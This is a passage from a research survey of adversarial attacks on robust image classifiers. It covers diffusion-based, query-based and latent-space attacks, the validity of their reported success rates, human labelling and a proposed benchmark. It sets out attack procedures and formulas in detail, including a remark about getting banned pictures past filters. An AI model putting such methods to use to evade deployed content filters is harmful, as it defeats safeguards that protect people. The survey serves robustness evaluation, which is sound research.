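Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026), in *ATLAS-AL*, instead aim to map whole regions of inputs that make a model fail. Their method, ATLAS, is a black-box search that needs no gradients. It fits a statistical model that predicts how adversarial an untested input will be, and a second model that corrects the first one's errors. It then queries inputs both along the predicted edge of the failure region and inside it, because a search that only followed the edge would sample the failures poorly.

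Gibson and colleagues report that ATLAS produced more representative sets of attacks than three other query-based methods on standard and adversarially trained classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet. Their tests on artificial functions show that mapping the target region is hard. With 650 queries and 100 input dimensions, about as many as a typical GAN code has, ATLAS correctly identified 23% of the region on one function and 20% on another. Without the correcting model, it identified 9% and 0.2%.

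## Diffusion-model attacks on adversarially trained classifiers

Diffusion models make more realistic photographs than GANs. Most attacks that use them alter a real test image, and these attacks have reduced the accuracy of some adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers to less than 10%. However, most of those classifiers are old designs that are probably far less robust than today's leading models.

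### From an image to a noisy code and back

All the attacks in this section use Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model. Its autoencoder compresses an image into a code $z_0$ and can decode the code back into an image. A separate denoising network works on the codes. During training, the model's developers mix random noise $n$ into each code:

$$z_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,n$$

The number $a_t$ falls from almost 1 towards 0 as the step $t$ rises, so noise gradually replaces the code. The network learns to predict the noise, with a text prompt such as the name of the class as a hint. Given its prediction $\hat n$, one denoising step estimates the clean code and then puts back a little less noise:

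$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\hat n}{\sqrt{a_t}}, \qquad z_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\,\hat n$$

Suppose one number in the code is 1, the noise at that position is 0.5, and $a_t$ is 0.64. The noisy value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. If the network predicts the noise correctly, the first formula recovers the 1. With $a_{t-1}$ = 0.81, the second gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.44 × 0.5 = 1.12, which contains less noise.

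This rule has no random part, so an attacker can run it in the other direction, which researchers call DDIM inversion. The attacker computes $\hat z_0$ and $\hat n$ from the cleaner code $z_{t-1}$ and uses them to produce the noisier one:

$$z_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\hat n$$

The inversion is approximate because it uses the noise prediction for $z_{t-1}$ in place of the one for $z_t$. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* that denoising the inverted code still almost rebuilds the original photograph. Starting from fresh random noise would produce a different picture.

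A typical attack on a given image then has four steps:

1. Encode the image.
2. Invert some or all of the denoising steps to get a noisy code.
3. Denoise the code again, changing it before or between the steps so that the classifier's loss rises.
4. Decode the result and show it to the classifier.

Early denoising steps mostly determine an image's structure and late steps mostly determine its details, so inverting only the last few steps limits how much the attack can change. Denoising also turns the attacker's changes into plausible image content, but this may weaken their effect.

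### White-box, transfer and query attacks

In a white-box version, the attacker backpropagates the gradient of the target's loss through the decoder and every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. The skip gradient reduces memory use by approximating the gradient at the noisy code as a multiple of the gradient at the final code. Gradient checkpointing computes the true gradient and saves memory by recalculating intermediate values as needed.

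White-box diffusion attacks work well on ordinary classifiers, but none of the four studies discussed here tested one on an adversarially trained classifier, so it is unclear how far such an attack could lower a robust model's accuracy.

The transfer versions use the gradient of a surrogate model in place of the target's. DiffAttack alters the noisy latent code while keeping the decoded image close to the original, and is also designed to disrupt the diffusion model's attention to the object. ACA (adversarial content attack) searches more freely, using momentum and the skip gradient, and can change the content of the scene.

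Small changes to the noisy code can alter the whole picture, so Jiang and colleagues developed a third transfer attack, APA (adversary preferences alignment). APA first trains a small set of extra weights in the denoising network on the single image under attack, so that denoising still reproduces that image after the code changes. It then takes ten gradient steps on the noisy code. To avoid exploiting quirks of the stand-in, it averages the gradient over image estimates from several stages of denoising.

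APA-SG uses the skip gradient, and APA-GC uses checkpointing. The tests used a ResNet-50 as the stand-in and nine other ordinary classifiers as targets. On average, ACA caused errors on 59.5% of images, APA-SG on 75.3% and APA-GC on 88.0%.

### Querying the target during denoising

Transfer attacks get no feedback from the target. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, let the attacker query the target for its class probabilities during denoising. They adapted six existing query attacks, including Square Attack, to search the diffusion code instead of the pixels. The one they used on robust models, ZOsignSGD, estimates the gradient from random trial changes:

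$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q\eta}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\left(S(z+\eta u_k) - S(z)\right)u_k$$

Here $S$ is the log-probability of the strongest wrong class, each $u_k$ is a random direction, η is 0.05 and $q$ is 30. The estimate $\hat g$ adds directions that raise $S$ and subtracts those that lower it. The attack then moves each number in the code up or down by a fixed amount, depending on the sign of $\hat g$, much as PGD moves pixels.

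Chen and colleagues invert the last five steps of a 20-step schedule. The attack makes six rounds of queries, one on the noisy code and one after each of the five denoising steps. It therefore makes at most 360 queries per image with 60 queries per round, or 720 with 120.

In each round, no number in the code may change by more than 0.1. The next round measures that limit from the new code, so the changes can add up, which helps the attack. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the version with separate rounds reduced accuracy to 21.8%, compared with 34.5% for a variant that spent all 360 queries on the noisy code under one limit.

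The attacker can also use the text prompt. Diffusion models usually exaggerate the difference between the noise predicted with a prompt and the noise predicted without one, which pulls the image towards the prompt. Chen and colleagues add a second pull towards the wrong class that the target currently ranks highest:

$$\tilde n = \hat n_{\text{none}} + w\,(\hat n_{\text{true}} - \hat n_{\text{none}}) + s\,(\hat n_{\text{wrong}} - \hat n_{\text{none}})$$

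The weight $w$ on the true class is 2.5, and $s$ is 1.5 or 2.5. Finding the wrong class takes one extra query per denoising step. A gentler alternative searches for a small change to the original prompt's embedding, which takes about as many queries as doubling the budget for the code.

### Accuracy on four adversarially trained models

Chen and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and four adversarially trained networks. Three are versions of Inception-v3, and the fourth, IncRes-v2ens, is an Inception-ResNet. The table shows the accuracy remaining after each attack. The transfer figures are averages over nine stand-in models, and the guided column uses $s$ = 2.5.

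| Model | Clean | DiffAttack | ACA | APA-GC | 60 queries per round | 120 queries per round | 120 queries, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3adv | 84.4% | 42.6% | 35.4% | 14.9% | 15.9% | 10.1% | 6.2% |
| Inc-v3ens3 | 79.4% | 40.9% | 32.6% | 16.1% | 12.5% | 8.1% | 4.1% |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 78.7% | 40.9% | 33.2% | 15.5% | 12.1% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| IncRes-v2ens | 90.3% | 51.2% | 40.4% | 19.6% | 21.3% | 13.2% | 7.5% |
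| Average | 83.2% | 43.9% | 35.4% | 16.5% | 15.5% | 9.6% | 5.5% |

Relative to the average clean accuracy, DiffAttack succeeds on about 47% of correctly classified images, ACA on 57%, and APA-GC on 80%. The query attack succeeds on 81% with the smaller budget, 88% with the larger one, and 93% with guidance.

At 60 queries, the query attack is only one point ahead of APA-GC on average, and APA-GC does better on two of the four models. The comparison may also understate the strength of transfer attacks, because all the stand-in models were ordinary networks rather than robust ones. In pixel space, robust stand-ins made transfer attacks on robust targets considerably stronger.

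Chen and colleagues did not run any pixel-space attack, query-based or transfer-based, on these four models. The most informative comparison would be a pixel-space query attack given the same 360 or 720 queries. Without it, we cannot separate the benefit of searching the latent code from the benefit of ignoring the pixel limit.

The changes are large by the usual standard. On ordinary targets, the unguided 120-query attack produced images with an average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel error) of 23.28 decibels. This corresponds to a typical change of about 17 brightness levels per pixel value, while the usual ImageNet limit is four.

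The 5.5% figure needs particular caution because some of the errors may be on images that no longer clearly show the original object. At $s$ = 2.5, the wrong class has the same weight in the denoising formula as the true one, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that strong guidance can introduce features of the wrong class. They did not ask people to label the images.

The weaker guidance setting, $s$ = 1.5, left 6.1% accuracy, and this result is easier to trust. Guidance of that strength, with no other change to the latent code, left an ordinary ResNet-50 with 85.2% accuracy, so it seldom turned one class into another by itself. The attack without guidance left 9.6% accuracy. That result avoids the problem of added class features, though it also lacks human labels.

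### How robust those models are

Chen and colleagues don't give the pixel limits used to train the four models, or their accuracy under AutoAttack. The three with "ens" in their names come from ensemble adversarial training (Tramèr et al., 2018), which adds one-step adversarial examples made on other networks to the training data. This method is mainly meant to resist transfer attacks, and it protects much less against white-box attacks than training on examples made with several PGD steps against the current model.

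An ordinary Inception-v3 kept 10.8% accuracy against the unguided attack with 60 queries per round and 5.3% with 120. The three adversarially trained Inception-v3 models averaged 13.5% and 8.4%, only about three points more. Either adversarial training gives almost no protection against this attack, or these particular models had little robustness to begin with.

Jiang and colleagues tested APA on the same three "ens" models and on ViT-B-CvSt, an adversarially trained vision transformer. They built the attacks using an ordinary ViT-B. They counted every misclassified image as a success, including images that the models had misclassified before the attack.

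| Target | Error without attack | ACA | APA-SG | APA-GC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ordinary | 4.8% | 58.8% | 67.6% | 74.8% |
| Inc-v3ens3 | 6.8% | 59.8% | 66.8% | 72.5% |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 8.9% | 62.2% | 67.4% | 73.6% |
| IncRes-v2ens | 2.6% | 53.6% | 63.1% | 71.4% |
| ViT-B-CvSt | 8.4% | 51.1% | 45.6% | 42.1% |

Ensemble adversarial training again made almost no difference. The transformer, ViT-B-CvSt, did much better, even though the stand-in was also a ViT-B. APA-GC added 34 points to ViT-B-CvSt's error, about half as much as it added on the other robust models. This target is probably the closest of the group to today's leading robust ImageNet models, several of which are also transformers. It is only one model, but its result suggests that the very low accuracies on the Inception models would not carry over to stronger ones.

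The order of the attacks is also reversed on the transformer, where ACA was the most effective and APA-GC the least. In Chen and colleagues' measurements, ACA altered images more, changing a typical pixel value by about 32 levels, compared with 22 for APA-GC. A possible explanation, which no experiment has tested, is that a robust model that relies on outlines and large shapes can resist subtle edits made for an ordinary stand-in model but still fail when an attack redraws part of the scene.

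The two studies report different accuracies for the models before any attack. Inc-v3ens3 misclassified 20.6% of clean images in Chen and colleagues' tests and 6.8% in Jiang and colleagues', though both used a 1,000-image set of the same kind. Differences in image resizing or in converted copies of the weights could explain the gap, which makes the absolute figures hard to compare across the studies. For example, the model's error rate under APA-GC was 83.9% in one study and 72.5% in the other.

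### NatADiff

*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) generates new images instead of altering existing ones. The images are meant to resemble unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. Such photographs often contain features associated with another class. For instance, a classifier that has learned to link sharks with the sea may misclassify a shark lying on sand.

NatADiff starts from random noise. It gives 80% of the text guidance to the true class and 20% to a prompt that names both the true and the wrong class, such as "banana and burger". Partway through denoising, it also starts following a stand-in classifier's gradient towards the wrong class. Cropping or rotating an image tends to stop fine pixel noise from working, so NatADiff averages the stand-in's scores over several transformed copies, which favours visible features over noise.

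At some steps, the attack adds noise again and repeats the denoising to repair damage to the picture. The targeted version picks a wrong class at random, and the untargeted version picks the wrong class whose name is closest in meaning to the true class's name.

Collins and colleagues made 2,000 images per experiment and tested them on an adversarially trained ResNet and an adversarially trained Inception network. The table gives the share of all images that each model misclassified, with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate model. "Classifier guidance" is a simpler diffusion attack without the prompt that names both classes.

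| Attack | Robust ResNet | Robust Inception | Ordinary Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (real photographs) | 3.0% | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| PGD | 4.9% | 8.1% | 11.8% |
| AutoAttack | 3.9% | 8.8% | 13.3% |
| DiffAttack | 35.3% | 43.3% | 47.1% |
| ACA | 49.8% | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| Classifier guidance, targeted | 31.4% | 33.5% | 35.0% |
| NatADiff, targeted | 55.3% | 58.9% | 60.1% |
| NatADiff, untargeted | 65.3% | 66.8% | 68.3% |

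The PGD and AutoAttack rows show transfer results. Collins and colleagues ran both attacks on the undefended ResNet-50, then tested the finished images on the robust models. The 3.9% therefore gives almost no information about how the robust ResNet would fare under a direct AutoAttack run.

The baseline in the first row is for real photographs, so it isn't a fair comparison for NatADiff, whose images come entirely from the diffusion model. That model sometimes generates a poor image of the class or an image of something else. A fair baseline would be the error rate on images that Stable Diffusion generates from the same class names with no attack, but the results don't include it.

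The classifier guidance row gives a rough idea of that baseline. Collins and colleagues found that this simpler attack mostly adds changes too small to see, which should rarely transfer to other models. Yet its targeted version caused errors on 31% to 40% of images on both robust models, with each of three surrogate models. Many of those images may have fooled the classifiers without any attack. If so, untargeted NatADiff adds closer to 33 percentage points of error than 65.

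Adversarial training again gave little protection. The robust Inception network misclassified 66.8% of the untargeted images and the ordinary one 68.3%. When Chen and colleagues ran NatADiff against their four models, they got a similar result, an average accuracy of 34.5%.

Collins and colleagues attribute both robust models to a 2018 paper on a competition between attacks and defences. They report neither the perturbation limits used in training nor any white-box robust accuracy, so there is no evidence that either model is strong by current standards. NatADiff might do as well against a leading robust model, since training on small pixel changes doesn't teach a classifier to ignore features of a second class, but none of these studies tested this.

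### A soft pixel limit in the Latent Transfer Attack

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, use only Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and skip the denoising. The attacker encodes a photograph, changes the code for 150 steps to raise a stand-in's loss, and decodes it. Unlike the other attacks here, this one includes a pixel limit, in the form of a penalty:

$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_r\left[L(f(r(x')), y)\right] - \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\left(|x'_i - x_i| - \varepsilon,\ 0\right), \qquad x' = \mathrm{dec}(z)$$

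The first term averages the loss over random resizing and cropping $r$, so that the attack still works after the target preprocesses the image. The second term, with λ = 10, penalises each of the $m$ pixel values that changes by more than ε = 16/255. Every tenth step, the attack also smooths the change to the code, which improves image quality but lowers the success rate.

PGD clips each pixel back to the limit, but this attack can exceed the limit whenever doing so raises the loss enough to outweigh the penalty. If every pixel value is over the limit by 4/255, the penalty is 10 × 4/255, or about 0.16. Lowering the correct class's probability from 0.50 to 0.42 raises the loss by 0.17, which is more than the penalty.

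The finished images exceed the limit of 16 levels. If no value had changed by more than that, every image would have a PSNR of at least 24.05 decibels, but the averages were between 18.75 and 22.26. Encoding and decoding a photograph without any attack already gives 25.98 decibels, equivalent to changing every value by about 13 levels, so a strict limit of 4/255 would rule out even the autoencoder's reconstructions. Varying ε between 4/255 and 32/255 hardly affected success on ordinary models, which is further evidence that the penalty barely constrains the search.

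Shaar and colleagues tested the attack on one adversarially trained target. Of the seven other attacks, DiffAttack was the strongest for each stand-in model. The last column gives the typical change per pixel value, calculated from the PSNR.

| Stand-in | DiffAttack success | Latent Transfer Attack success | Typical change, Latent Transfer Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 46.5% | 57.6% | 20 levels |
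| ResNet-152 | 47.9% | 58.3% | 20 levels |
| VGG-16 | 54.0% | 74.4% | 29 levels |

Shaar and colleagues describe the target only as a commonly used adversarially trained model of the ensemble type. They do not give its name, training limit or clean accuracy, so readers cannot judge whether it is strong by current standards.

The missing clean accuracy could matter a lot. Six pixel-space attacks, each with three stand-ins, all scored between 40.9% and 46.6% on the robust model, while the same attacks ranged from 15.2% to 66.6% on an ordinary ViT-B/16. This narrow range suggests the robust model may misclassify many of the images before any attack. If its clean error is around 40%, the Latent Transfer Attack adds fewer than 20 points with either ResNet as the stand-in.

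They also attacked a classifier protected by randomised smoothing, which averages its predictions over many noisy copies of an image. Their attack succeeded 62.4% to 82.0% of the time, compared with 40.6% to 49.5% for DiffAttack. On both targets, the success rate was highest with the VGG-16 stand-in, whose images had changed by nearly twice the stated limit and about seven times the usual 4/255.

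## Whether the success rates can be compared

The Latent Transfer Attack succeeded on up to 74.4% of images against a robust model, and AutoAttack succeeds on 21.3% against the leading CIFAR-10 model. These rates don't show which attack is stronger, because the two tests used different models and images, allowed different amounts of change to the images and gave the attacker different access.

### What has to match

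The same attack can have very different success rates on different models and images. *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) reports that DiffAttack succeeded on 88.4% of images against an adversarially trained ResNet-50. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) reports 45.2% for DiffAttack, also against an adversarially trained ResNet-50. *AdvDiff* started from images generated by a diffusion model, while *SCOOTER* used real photographs that its model classified correctly with very high confidence, which are probably harder to attack. The two networks may also have been trained differently.

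Success rates are comparable only if the attacks are also allowed the same amount of change to the image. On their robust ResNet-50, Dai and colleagues measured a success rate of 56.2% for AutoAttack with a pixel limit of 8/255, and 92.4% for their own diffusion attack, AdvDiff, which has no pixel limit. The 36-point gap combines the effects of a better search and of removing the limit. Dai and colleagues say that a clear comparison isn't possible, because a generated image has no original with a known label.

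The attacker's access to the model matters just as much. AutoAttack is far weaker against a robust model when the attacker has to build the images on an ordinary substitute model.

An attack's success rate also depends on how many queries it is allowed. Chen and colleagues tested their diffusion attack on two ordinary models with different query limits. Accuracy fell from 53.9% with at most 180 queries per image to 7.4% with at most 1,440.

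*AttackBench* (2024) compares 102 gradient attacks using the same models, data and computing budget. It scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result any of them achieved, across a range of perturbation sizes, because an attack can do better than the others at 8/255 but worse at 4/255. It also found five programming errors in attack code and inconsistent results from different implementations of the same attack, so testers should compare the same software versions.

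*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out that such a score depends on which attacks are in the pool, and extends the comparison to ensembles that share one total query budget. Without a shared budget, an ensemble of ten attacks with 1,000 queries each gets 10,000 queries, while a single attack gets 1,000.

Finally, success rates can be compared only if testers count success the same way. They should leave out images the model got wrong before the attack, and they should test the saved image file. When Chen and colleagues tested an older query attack, Latent-HSJA, the classifier put many of its images back in their original class once they were saved with the usual 256 brightness levels.

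### The main results side by side

Gains in the table are in percentage points of accuracy lost, errors added or success rate, depending on what each study reported.

| Attack | Target | Pixel limit | Access | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Four robust ImageNet models | 4/255 | White-box | PGD-100 | 1.6 to 4.3 |
| Adaptive attack | "Ensemble everything everywhere", CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | White-box | AutoAttack | 50.9 |
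| Transfer attacks, robust stand-ins | Robust ImageNet models | 4/255 | Transfer | Ordinary stand-ins | 6.4 on average |
| Latent Attack | Robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models | 8/255 | White-box | PGD-10 | −0.05 and 0.14 |
| LAFEAT | 12 mostly conventional CIFAR-10 models | 8/255 | White-box | AutoAttack | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| LAFEAT | Eight other CIFAR-10 defences | 8/255 | White-box | AutoAttack | 0.22 to 2.26 |
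| GAN attack by Song and colleagues | Robust MNIST network | None | White-box | PGD at 0.3 | Not comparable |
| Style attack | Two robust CIFAR-10 models | None | White-box | PGD at about 8/255 | 34.4 and 45.4 |
| Normalising-flow attack | PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model | None | White-box | Random code changes | 40.7 |
| AdvDiff | Robust ImageNet ResNet-50 | None | White-box | AutoAttack at 8/255 | 36.2 |
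| Unguided query attack by Chen and colleagues | Four Inception-type ImageNet models | None | Up to 720 queries | APA-GC, a transfer attack | 6.9 |
| APA-GC | ViT-B-CvSt, ImageNet | None | Transfer | No attack | 33.7 |
| NatADiff, untargeted | Robust ImageNet ResNet | None | Transfer | Real photographs | 62.3 |
| Latent Transfer Attack | One robust ImageNet model | 16/255, as a penalty | Transfer | DiffAttack | 10.4 to 20.4 |

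Every gain above ten points comes either from a defence whose gradients misled AutoAttack or from an attack without a firm pixel limit.

The baselines make the large gains hard to interpret. Of the generator attacks here, only the style attack and AdvDiff had a measurable gain over a white-box pixel attack on the same model, and in both cases only the pixel attack had a limit. Song and colleagues came closest to a fair test when they compared the generator and PGD under a larger limit.

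### How a counted success can be a correct answer

An attack succeeds only if people still see the original class. For $N$ images that the model classified correctly before the attack, the success rate should therefore be

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x'_i) \neq y_i \ \text{ and people see } y_i \text{ in } x'_i\right]$$

Most studies of generator attacks check only whether the classifier's prediction changes, not whether the image keeps its original class. Suppose one attack changes the prediction on 60% of images, and 95% of those keep their class. Another changes the prediction on 80%, but only 65% of those keep their class. Counting only the images that meet both conditions, the success rates are 57% and 52%, so the first attack is stronger even though its published rate would be lower.

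Robust classifiers make this problem worse. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, describe a targeted attack as drawing images from a product of two distributions:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x') \propto p(y_t \mid x')^c \; e^{-D(x, x')}$$

The first factor is larger for images that the classifier assigns to the wrong class $y_t$, and $c$ sets its weight. The second is larger for images closer to the original, measured by a distance $D$ that the attacker chooses.

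Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to call a frog a dog. Changing the texture has a distance of 2, and giving the animal a dog's head has a distance of 5. An ordinary classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for either image. With $c = 1$, the logarithms of the products are −2.1 and −5.1, so the attack chooses the texture change. A robust classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.01 for the texture change, which lowers its value to −6.6, so the attack chooses the dog's head instead. If people also see a dog in that image, the classifier is right, but the test counts its answer as an error.

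Images that a robust classifier scores highly for a class tend to look like that class, so an attack often either fails or produces an image of the wrong object. Zhang and colleagues try to limit this by generating several candidates. Among those that rank the target class equally high, their cautious rule picks the one with the lowest probability for that class, since a very confident prediction may mean the object has changed. This rule substitutes for human labels, and nobody knows how well it works in general.

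Dai and colleagues call such images "flipped-label" examples and found them often in GAN attacks. When they attacked with BigGAN, the share of generated images that resembled real ones fell from 0.95 to 0.81. The share of real images that resembled generated ones rose from 0.21 to 0.35, which they attribute to images of other classes. The changes for AdvDiff were small, from 0.94 to 0.90 and from 0.73 to 0.75. These measures compare whole collections, so they don't measure how many individual labels flipped. Fewer studies have people label the images directly. In Song and colleagues' test on a robust MNIST network, workers didn't see the intended digit in about one in seven of the images that fooled the network.

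### What people noticed in SCOOTER

Fazlija and colleagues tested whether people can tell that an image has been altered. They ran three colour-based and three diffusion-based attacks on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 4/255, using 2,966 ImageNet photographs. The model classified every photograph correctly before the attacks, so both ways of counting success give the same rate.

The study used answers from 346 people who passed tests of colour vision, comprehension and attention. Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 successful adversarial images from one attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

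| Attack | How it changes the image | People | Success rate | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 74 | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Recolours chosen regions | 61 | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours regions with colours from real scenes | 61 | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Changes a diffusion model's code | 50 | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
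| AdvPP | Samples near the original with a diffusion model | 50 | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Searches a diffusion model's code more freely | 50 | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

People noticed the changes from all six attacks. Fazlija and colleagues had decided to treat ratings within 0.2 points of each other as equivalent, and the smallest gap, for AdvPP, was 1.1. Natural Color Fool had by far the highest success rate and the worst rating, while AdvPP fooled the model least often and looked the most real. The earlier paper on AdvPP, *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023), had asked people to pick the altered photograph from a pair and concluded that its images were hard to detect.

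Automated measures did not match these ratings. The Fréchet distance, which compares the altered images as a group with the real ones, ranked Natural Color Fool best and AdvPP worst. Sample size may partly explain this, because small samples inflate the distance and AdvPP produced only about 240 successful images, compared with about 2,700 for Natural Color Fool. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, flagged at least 89% of the altered images from each of four attacks, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's.

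The participants judged whether an image looked modified, not what it showed. An unnaturally red lizard, for example, looks edited but is still a lizard. So we can't use the ratings to determine how many of the successful images still show their original class. ACA's images are the most doubtful. Fazlija and colleagues describe them as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, usually with the main object in an abstract form.

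### A pixel limit doesn't guarantee the label either

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) reversed the usual attack by looking for changes within the pixel limit that alter what people see but not the model's prediction. For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program found the closest digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to guide the change. The researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

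The program changed the class of 21% of the digits with a limit of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.4, the program changed 37% and editing by hand changed 88%.

One model they tested was mathematically guaranteed to be at least 87% accurate for any change up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that limit, the model kept the original label for 96% but agreed with people on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-edited digits. The guarantee is correct, but it assumes that the original label still applies after the change.

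Training for robustness made these errors more common. When people saw a new class in an image perturbed within the 0.3 limit, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time and a PGD-trained network never did. That comparison uses only about 20 images, but models also did steadily worse as the perturbation limit used in training increased.

These limits are about 10 to 13 times the usual 8/255, so the result doesn't carry over directly to CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can fool people on CIFAR-10, and that 16/255 can make an ImageNet cat look like a print on a shower curtain.

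But labels can also become unclear at 8/255, at least when the attack targets a very robust model. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their leading model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled them. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the correct class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the human labellers chose the same wrong class as the model. The remaining images showed no clear object.

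Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three raters from one team are too few for a precise estimate. The model also misclassifies about 630 test images without any attack, and some of those may be unclear themselves. Still, doubtful labels affect about 7% of the test set here, more than 40 times LAFEAT's largest gain on a conventional model.

### The dispute over pixel limits

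Supporters of unrestricted attacks argue that real attackers don't have to obey the limit on perturbation size. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, recolour it or generate a new one. Collins and colleagues add that small perturbations don't resemble the errors classifiers make in ordinary use. An ordinary misclassified photograph contains no perturbation, so defences designed to remove or resist perturbations may not help.

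This is a good argument for testing larger changes, but it also makes a high success rate less impressive. If attackers may submit any picture, they can use an ordinary photograph that the model already misclassifies. The robust Swin-L with 79.7% clean accuracy misclassifies about one ImageNet photograph in five, so an attacker could find one by trying a few. A generator attack has to work better than that, or produce a particular picture that the attacker needs.

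Supporters of the limit say it makes robustness measurable. Anyone can check whether a pixel has changed by more than 8/255, and two groups can compare results without hiring people to label images. Mathematical guarantees also need an exact set of permitted images. Supporters add that changes within the limit usually preserve the correct label, since even on the leading CIFAR-10 model, about 93% of the test images fell outside Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid group.

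Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect measure of distance between images would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Suppose images of the same class were always closer together under some measure than images of different classes. A program could then label any new image without error by finding the nearest labelled one. Any practical limit on how far an attack may change an image will therefore forbid some harmless changes or allow some that alter the class.

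If the goal is to decide which attack searches better, the supporters of the limit have the stronger case, because an attack with more freedom should find more errors even if its search is no better. The argument about real attackers concerns how much damage they could do, and measuring that damage requires human labels.

### A test that would settle the comparison

A decisive experiment would attack several leading robust models, with an ordinary model of the same architecture as a control. Every attack would have white-box access and the same computing time per image, including time spent running the generator. Comparing five attacks would separate the effects that existing studies mix together.

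| Attack | Limit on the finished image | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack on the final scores | 8/255 | The standard baseline |
| Pixel attack guided by hidden features | 8/255 | The value of hidden features, compared with the baseline |
| Generator attack with clipping | 8/255 | The value of searching the code, compared with the baseline |
| Generator attack without clipping | None | The value of dropping the limit, compared with the clipped version |
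| Pixel attack with a larger limit | Raised until people notice it as often as the unclipped generator attack | Whether a generator makes better use of large changes |

The limits in the table are for CIFAR-10; on ImageNet, 4/255 would replace 8/255. The clipped generator attack needs one adjustment, because encoding and decoding a photograph can by itself exceed the limit. The attacker can add only the difference that the code change makes:

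$$x' = P\left(x + G(z + \zeta) - G(z)\right)$$

Here $z$ is the original image's code, $\zeta$ is the change to that code, and $P$ clips the pixels. When $\zeta = 0$, the formula returns the original photograph exactly. Two further controls would show how many errors come from decoding the unchanged code and how many come from random code changes the same size as $\zeta$.

All attacks should be tested on the same images, drawn at random from those that every model classifies correctly. Measuring small gains requires nearly the whole CIFAR-10 test set and a count of the images on which two attacks disagree. Suppose that, out of 10,000 images, a hidden-feature attack succeeds on 14 where the baseline fails, and the baseline succeeds on two where the hidden-feature attack fails. The net gain is 12 images, or 0.12 percentage points, with a standard error of about four images.

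A random sample of 1,000 images would be enough for the human labels. Five people would label each image without knowing which attack made it, choosing among the original class, the model's answer, several other classes and "unclear". They should label failed attacks as well as successful ones, because a model is also wrong if it keeps its answer when the attack has changed the image's class. Labelling the originals and the results of all five attacks on one model would take 30,000 judgements, fewer than the 34,600 ratings in SCOOTER.

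The report on such a test should give, for each model and attack:

- accuracy before and after the attack
- the share of originally correct images that the model gets wrong while people still see the true class
- the share on which people agree with the model's new answer, and the share they find unclear
- the typical and largest pixel changes
- the computing time, with success plotted against it
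- the saved images, so that others can check the limits and repeat the labelling

A second round could repeat the comparison with black-box access, giving every attack the same number of queries and the same stand-in models, including robust ones.
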